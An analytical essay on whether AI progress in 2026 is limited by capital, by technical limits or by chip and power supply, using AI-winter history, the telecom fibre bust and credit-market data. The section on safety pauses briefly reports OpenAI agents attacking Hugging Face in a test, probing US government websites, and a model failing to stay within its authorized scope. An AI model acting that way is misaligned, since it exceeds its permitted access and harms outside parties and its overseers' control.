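AI researchers had promised much more than translation. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organization in much less than 25 years. By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outside opinion on the field and asked the mathematician James Lighthill for one.

In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill accepted that researchers had made respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of attempts to link the two by building general-purpose robots. His main technical explanation for the field's disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. If a program has 30 options at each step, there are 729 million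 ways to take six steps and 656 billion ways to take eight, so a computer twice as fast can't search even one step further in the same time. Programs succeeded only when people gave them a lot of knowledge about the particular problem.

This was a reasonable criticism of the methods of the time, but Lighthill was less independent than he seemed. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered him at the outset. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). He writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, which would mean it wanted the cut before Lighthill gave his technical verdict.

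Accounts of what happened next conflict. Bundy, who was a young researcher in Edinburgh at the time, blames the Lighthill report for drastic cuts around the world in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Haigh doubts that there was a general winter. He found that membership of the main American computing society's AI group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The members may have been sharing less money, but the field plainly hadn't stopped. Even in Britain, where the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, some research continued until the government's Alvey programme revived the field in the 1980s.

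The United States had its own reasons for tightening funding. According to Technology's Stories, a history publication, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, made cuts because the promised machines had not appeared. But Congress had also limited the department's basic research to work with a direct military use in 1969, four years before Lighthill's report. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA's money for the three leading university laboratories hardly fell, although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results.

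In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. One of them, HARPY, may have exceeded the goals, but nobody had settled in advance how to test it, and ARPA cancelled a planned five-year extension, ending its work on speech recognition. Of these AI cases, this one comes closest to funders abandoning something that worked.

IBM kept going and hired two of the project's researchers, James and Janet Baker. They wrote a program that recognized sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it needed about an hour per sentence. For a sentence lasting five seconds, that is 720 times too slow. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they take about 14 years to become 720 times faster, however much anyone spends on speech research. ARPA, by then called DARPA, resumed funding speech research on a large scale in 1984. In 1997 the Bakers'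 own company released a dictation program for ordinary PCs with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Slow computers probably delayed that program more than the funding cut did.

### The expert-system bust

The boom of the 1980s depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC, was the best advertisement for expert systems. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

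*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Governments also invested. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, and Feigenbaum persuaded Washington that the project was a serious economic threat. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and advanced computers. One of its goals was a self-driving military vehicle.

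The market for Lisp machines, the specialized workstations that ran much of this software, collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations had become a cheaper alternative. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of that year and cancelled new AI spending under the initiative in 1988. Haigh notes that federal budget cuts contributed, but the projects had also disappointed.

Expert systems were expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well worth paying to save $40 million. A company that needed the same staff to save $4 million would have lost $2 million a year. Senator adds that the systems were unreliable outside their narrow subjects, couldn't learn, and often automated only a small part of a job, such as diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time.

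Japan's government kept funding the Fifth Generation project into the 1990s, but it still ended without achieving its original goals. This is the clearest evidence that money wasn't the main problem. Some of the technology survived the collapse, as companies such as Oracle built rule-based features into their databases. The collapse also didn't affect every country, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

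### Neural networks in the lean years

While expert systems were booming, most AI researchers ignored neural networks, the basis of current methods. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Researchers who kept working on them often called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, which gave them some protection when AI went out of fashion.

The bust may even have helped neural-network researchers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that displaced expert systems gave them enough power to run networks with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton trained such networks with back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, went to AT&T and developed networks that could read handwriting, a task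 Lighthill had considered out of reach.

This work survived because a small group could make progress with a few salaries and ordinary computers. Those computers kept improving throughout both winters because offices, banks and households were buying them.

### The telecommunications bust

The telecommunications bust after 2000 is a better precedent for the capital claim, because the technology worked. Investors had paid for long-distance fibre-optic networks because they expected internet traffic to grow enormously. Traffic grew, but not fast enough to fill all the new capacity at profitable prices. Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

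The largest projects, at companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3, cost about $10–14 billion each, or $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is 8 to 12 times as much, although not all of it is for AI.

Investors lost their money, but the fibre stayed in the ground. If a network cost $10 billion to build and a new owner bought it for $1 billion after a bankruptcy, that owner could charge a tenth of the planned price and earn the same rate of return, leaving aside running costs. Fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. It was therefore still usable when demand caught up, and it gave later internet companies cheap capacity.

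Senator treats the internet as a boom that eventually met expectations, despite the trouble after the 1990s. Investors can therefore be right about a technology and still lose most of their investment.

### Why chips leave less behind

AI chips can't sit unused for as long as fibre, because they lose value faster. If compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, the original price of a chip will buy 3.7 times as much computing power after five years. If new chips are easy to get by then, the old one will be worth at most about 27% of its original price, even if it still works perfectly. After ten years, it will be worth at most about 7%.

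Compute could still become very cheap for a few years after a crash. According to Epoch AI's figures, operating a data center accounts for only about a tenth of its full yearly cost, so someone who bought one for almost nothing could supply computing power at about a tenth of the usual cost until the chips wore out or became too inefficient to run. Researchers who still had some money would benefit, as neural-network researchers did from cheap workstations.

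The buildings, power connections and cooling last longer than the chips. They make up roughly a third of what a data center costs to build, and a later owner could install new chips in them. Trained models don't wear out, though newer ones may make them obsolete.

| Boom | Money involved | What it left, or would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, to 1966 | $12–20 million over ten years | Advances in linguistics and programming, and a few working systems |
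| Expert systems, 1980s | About $1 billion in 1985 | Rule-based features in business software |
| Telecommunications, around 2000 | $10–14 billion for each of the largest projects | Fibre that lasts for decades |
| AI, 2026 | About $777 billion of hyperscaler capex in one year | Chips useful for perhaps five or six years, longer-lived buildings and power connections, and trained models |

### What is different now

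Haigh thinks early AI was vulnerable because it depended on a handful of laboratories, expensive computers and a few government sponsors. It had few products that could attract other funding. AI developers now have large revenues from customers, and Google can also draw on its other businesses. Senator points out that today's AI hardware comes from some of the best-capitalized companies in the world, whereas Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories.

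Rivalry between the United States and China might also keep money coming, but a government is unlikely to keep funding AI to beat a rival once it stops believing the technology will deliver. Fear of Japan helped start the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, yet DARPA cut its AI spending about five years later, while Japan's Fifth Generation project was still running.

A collapse could do more damage today mainly because research now needs so much more money. IBM could easily continue speech research when ARPA stopped paying $3 million a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 2,000 times as much after adjusting for inflation, and very few organizations could replace that money. Small groups could still look for better algorithms, but they couldn't afford to test them at the scale of the leading models, where Gundlach and colleagues think much of the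 benefit appears.

Hardware might also improve more slowly. AI companies are now among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so if they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop better ones. Researchers in the earlier AI winters didn't face this problem, because their budgets made up a tiny part of the computer market.

### How much a few cases can show

None of these collapses ended progress in its field, but there are too few to rule out that a future one could. Even if each of the three in AI had a 50% chance of stopping its field for good, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that all three fields survived. The sample may also be biased, because historians are more likely to write about a field that recovered than about one that was forgotten.

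The AI cases are better evidence that disappointing results can cause funders to withdraw than that losing funding can stop a technology that works. In translation and expert systems, results had fallen well short of the promises before most of the money went. ARPA's speech programme is a partial exception, but it was small and IBM could continue the work. The telecommunications companies had a technology that worked, but their customers could use the existing fibre without further research, whereas AGI would require new advances.

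We also cannot say how long the winters delayed progress. Neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. More funding in the 1970s and 1980s might have made that happen sooner, but the breakthrough also required millions of labelled photographs from the internet and fast graphics chips developed for video games, and no AI budget of the time would have paid for either.

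## How to tell a shortage of money from a technical limit

Investors fund AI companies according to what they expect the technology to do, so bad technical news can end funding long before anyone reaches a technical limit. Therefore, even though some AI companies are struggling to pay their bills while capability is still rising, we cannot conclude that capital matters more than technical limits.

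### How a small disappointment can end funding

Suppose a developer asks investors for $100 billion for an expansion. The investors think it has a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion and will otherwise earn nothing. The expected return is $200 billion, so the expansion is worth financing. Then the developer releases a model slightly worse than people had hoped, and the investors lower their estimate to 4%. The expected return falls to $80 billion, and they refuse to pay. The break-even point is 5%, so a small change of opinion near that point determines whether the developer gets the whole $100 billion or nothing.

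Whether the company faced a capital constraint or a technical limit depends on whether the investors were right. If the chance was still 10%, further progress was possible but nobody would finance it, which is a capital constraint. If the disappointing model showed that current methods had stopped improving, the investors were responding to a technical limit. An outsider could mistake the second case for the first, because both leave a company with working products and no money.

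Funding can also end without any technical news. Suppose the $2 trillion would arrive in five years and investors think the chance of earning it is 8%. If they require a return of 7% a year, that chance is worth $114 billion today. If they require 12%, it is worth only $91 billion, so they won't pay $100 billion for it, even though they still put the chance at 8%.

Lenders judge the same expansion differently because they are repaid with interest but get no share of the $2 trillion. They care mainly about whether customers will pay enough over the next few years to cover the debt. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* (2 December 2026) reports more than $500 billion of AI-related debt issued during the year. As the industry borrows more, its funding depends more on ordinary sales and less on hopes of AGI.

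### What each kind of stop would look like

A shortage of money, a technical limit and a shortage of chips or power would each affect the market for computing power differently. The last two columns give the signs in 2026.

| | Capital constraint | Technical limit | Supply limit | January–September 2026 | October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Fall | Hold up at first | Rise | Rose | Rose, then fell for small clusters |
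| Chips and customers | Idle chips | Chips in use at first | Customers waiting | Customers waiting | Some unsold servers |
| Credit | Dearer | Unchanged at first | Little changed | Readily available | Much dearer for weak borrowers |
| Gains per unit of compute | Steady | Shrink before credit tightens | Steady | No visible fall | No visible fall |

The last row is the most informative and the hardest to fill in. Epoch's capability index has kept rising, but without figures for training compute, a modest fall in the gain per unit of compute could go unnoticed.

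Chip rents are easier to observe but can mislead, because a shortage of money can push them either way. If AI developers can't pay their rent, the chips they were renting return to the market and rents fall. If data center builders can't borrow, fewer new chips arrive and rents rise, as they would in a physical shortage. One way to tell a shortage of money from a physical shortage is to check whether builders with plenty of cash can still get chips and power.

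Rents also fall when the industry builds too much. Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, compares AI chips to the fibre networks of 2000 and warns that prices will go into "freefall" if GPU supply exceeds demand (IBTimes UK, *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*). Installed chips are cheap to run, so owners competing for customers can cut prices a long way. Lenders would then stop financing new chips, but the original cause would be too much investment.

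### The shortage of chips, memory and power

For most of 2026, the signs pointed to a supply limit. GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. In April, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to reserve GPUs for later.

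Rents then rose faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and late October they rose 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. The figures come from the price tracker Ornn, via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. If rents had followed the usual 30% yearly improvement in compute per dollar, they would have fallen by about a quarter in a year.

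Several shortages contributed to the high rents for chips. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia listed power, grid connections, memory and chip manufacturing in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). By July, the best GPUs and high-bandwidth memory had sold out for the rest of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks electricity explains the rents. A new chip is useless without power, so a power shortage raises the rent of chips that are already connected, even when chipmakers have more to sell.

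A power shortage can look like financial trouble. In late November, S&P cut the rating of bonds that Edged Compute had sold to build a data center in Chicago. Delays in power transmission had pushed the opening into 2028, so investors would have to wait longer for the rent that repays them. If investors now charge Edged Compute more to borrow, the original cause is the delay in power transmission.

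Caution about money also made the shortage worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Axios reports that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. So some of Anthropic's customers went unserved because the company was unwilling to bet on future sales, and more chips on the market might not have changed that.

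### Dearer credit since October

AI shares and bonds began to fall in October, while chips were still scarce and chip rents were still rising. Nvidia's shares lost 7.6% between the start of the month and the 23rd. Investors worried about whether AI spending would pay off.

The bond market reacted most strongly against CoreWeave, a company that specializes in renting out AI chips. It loses money and owes nearly $50 billion. The price of a credit default swap, which insures against a borrower failing to repay, is a rough measure of how likely investors think a default is. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reports that in mid-October, insuring $100 of Oracle's bonds cost a record $2.88 a year, and insuring $100 of CoreWeave's cost more than $10.

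By early December, lenders were treating AI companies very differently. The table shows how spreads changed, according to Reuters. A spread is the extra interest a bond pays compared with a safe one, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points |
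| Data-center projects | 118 basis points |
| Oracle | 178 basis points |
| CoreWeave | 557 basis points |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%, and the company plans to avoid more borrowing of this kind through 2027. But it expects to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan secured by chips, which would cover more than 90% of the cost of the equipment. In KSL's *Private credit roundup*, James Martin, a credit strategist at SMBC, said "there is still a price" at which lenders will finance unfinished projects.

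Investors' retreat to safer kinds of lending can be an early warning of a shortage of money. In a September column for the *Wall Street Journal*, republished by Mint, Jonathan Weil recalls that the American mortgage company Freddie Mac needed to sell ordinary shares in November 2007 but instead sold $6 billion of preferred stock, which absorbs losses less effectively. The government took control of the company ten months later. CoreWeave's turn to secured loans is a similar sign of distrust. But Anthropic sold a record amount of ordinary shares in November, so investors were still willing to take the riskiest position in at least one AI company.

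The reasons lenders give have little to do with AI's capabilities. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that more than 30 people involved in data-center financing all said raising cash had become significantly harder. A large European bank was close to its lending limit for the sector, and one hedge fund rejected a deal because the tenant could leave if construction ran more than three months late. Yields on the highest-rated data-center bonds rose from below 5% in January to nearly 7%. On $10 billion of debt, that adds about $200 million a year in interest.

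A bank that has reached its limit for one industry can't lend more to it, however good the technology is. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk* likewise attributed the October fall in bond prices more to the amount of new debt than to borrowers becoming less creditworthy. This is the best evidence in 2026 for a shortage of money, though so far the shortage mainly affects the weaker companies.

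### Falling rents in November

Rents for at least some chips started to fall in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, the hourly rent of a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November and then recovered slightly. The rent had more than doubled since January, so it was probably still about twice its January level.

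Prices on longer contracts fell further, which matters more because those prices reflect what people expect over several years. One executive reported falls of 30–40%, and the head of Featherless AI said he had signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20% below October's average. But these are only two accounts from people who rent chips, and private contracts are hard to observe.

SpaceX's price cuts attracted the most attention. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a SemiAnalysis report that the company had cut the hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 to between $10 and $12. New Street Research told clients that SpaceX was bringing prices for small customers closer to what large ones already paid, and doesn't see the cut as a collapse, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu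 hiệu hạ nhiệt*, a Vietnamese business report.

In the Chinese technology report *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* from IT之家, Elon Musk claims that rents are falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for the large, closely connected clusters used in training. His company, SpaceX, sells this capacity, so he has an interest in saying that demand is strong. If he is right, though, we can't infer much from the falling rents for small clusters about whether frontier developers are short of money.

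SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, although neither company has confirmed this. SpaceX is offering the chips to new tenants at about $5 an hour each. At that price they would bring in $2.2 billion a year, about 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX annually once all its capacity arrives. Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion, so it probably wouldn't be giving up the chips for lack of cash.

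Government policy may explain part of the fall in rents. CafeF reports that new American restrictions on exporting advanced chips have left spare capacity in some markets. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free even more capacity for American developers. Rents would then fall because some customers were no longer allowed to rent, even if they still had the money.

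Customers are using more AI. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 39% that month, so total spending grew only 8%, compared with 40% in October. These figures cover a single month, but if the pattern lasted, developers would be doing far more work for little extra revenue, and would find it harder to pay for new chips even while their models improved.

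### The claim that capital is the bottleneck

The claim that capital is the main bottleneck in building data centers comes from an article that The Information published and labelled as partner content. The article reports a panel discussion with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out chips and need outside money to buy them. Such companies want lenders to believe that customers are certain to come and only the money is missing.

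The executives' claims were more modest than the headline. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, said the difficulty can be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centers take years to build and customers appear much faster. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said lenders will always pay for construction backed by contracts with creditworthy customers.

Over three months in the autumn, spreads rose 61 basis points on bonds for a data center leased to Amazon and 290 basis points on bonds for one leased to CoreWeave. Lenders do care who the tenant is, as Robbins said, but they charged more even when the tenant was Amazon, one of the world's richest companies.

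The lenders who spoke to Bloomberg have the opposite interest, because they can charge more if borrowers think money is scarce. Bond prices are better evidence than either side's statements, and they show that capital had become scarce for some neoclouds by November. This doesn't mean capital was limiting AI progress, since frontier developers may still be able to rent from richer companies.

### Pauses for safety and limits set by governments

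Some of the stops in 2026 were for safety reasons, not because of a shortage of money or a technical limit. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning and says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. According to a Reuters account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

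A long pause in training could look like a shortage of money or a technical limit. Training chips would sit idle or move to serving customers, as they would if money were short, and capability would stop rising while the company kept paying for compute, as it would at a technical limit. A developer might also cite safety to hide either problem. A developer short of money would probably start giving up leases, while one with a disappointing model would still make slow progress after training resumed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model.

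Short pauses also slow progress too little to explain a real plateau. If the index rises 16 points a year, a six-week halt lowers that year's gain by about two points. A halt would have to last about eight months to cut the gain from 16 points to 5.

Government limits could last much longer. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan laws on AI systems and data centers. Investors quoted in CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress* expect little effect on spending in 2027 because many projects are already under way, but possibly a larger effect from 2028 to 2030. Limits on construction would make existing chips scarcer and more expensive to rent. They could also make it easier for approved projects to borrow, since fewer companies would be selling bonds.

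Restrictions on models would instead lower rents, because developers would need less computing power to serve customers. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model. Longer restrictions could cost a developer a lot of revenue even if its models were improving and investors still trusted it.

### Predictions for 2027–2029

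The capital claim and the infeasibility claim imply different answers to the following questions. The thresholds are judgments, and time lost to safety pauses or government orders doesn't count toward them.

| Date | Measure | If money runs short | If current methods reach a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Hourly rent of a B200, $9.52 in late November 2026 | Below $5, with data-center spreads at least 100 basis points wider than in early December 2026 | At least $5 when yearly gains on Epoch's index first fall below 5 points |
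| End of 2028 | Quarterly capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, $208.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Below $188 billion for two quarters running, while the index still gains at least 10 points a year | Above $188 billion when yearly gains on the index first fall below 5 points |
| End of 2028 | Index points gained per doubling of research compute, about 8 in 2026 | At least 7 | Below 5 |
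| End of 2028 | Google's best model compared with OpenAI's | Google at least 10 points ahead on the index | Within 5 points of each other, and both gaining less than 5 a year |
| End of 2029 | Index gain in 2029, if capex has fallen by at least 10% and recovered by the end of 2028 | At least 10 points | Below 5 points |

The starting rent comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Ordinary improvement in chips would lower it to about $7.30 in a year, so a fall below $5 would need another explanation. Overbuilding could cause such a fall, so the prediction also requires borrowing to become more expensive. The capital spending figure comes from Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*, and $188 billion is 10% below it.

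The figure of 8 points per doubling is rough and assumes that research compute quadruples each year. Slower growth in compute shouldn't reduce the gain per doubling, and might raise it if researchers kept finding better algorithms. The gain can be estimated from Anthropic's public accounts. A result between 5 and 7 points would not settle whether a shortage of money or a technical limit was responsible.

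A shortage of money should hurt OpenAI much more than Google, whereas a technical limit would stop both, so comparing the two companies can help show which is the cause. Google would first have to catch up with OpenAI, at least on ARC-AGI-3. If it then took the lead, that would be evidence of a money shortage only if OpenAI had cut its research compute, because Google could also pull ahead through better research.

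The 2029 prediction is the most direct test of whether money was the problem, because it covers what happens after spending recovers. It will apply only if spending has fallen and recovered in time. If spending never falls that far and the index still gains at least 10 points a year through 2029, both claims will have failed for those three years.
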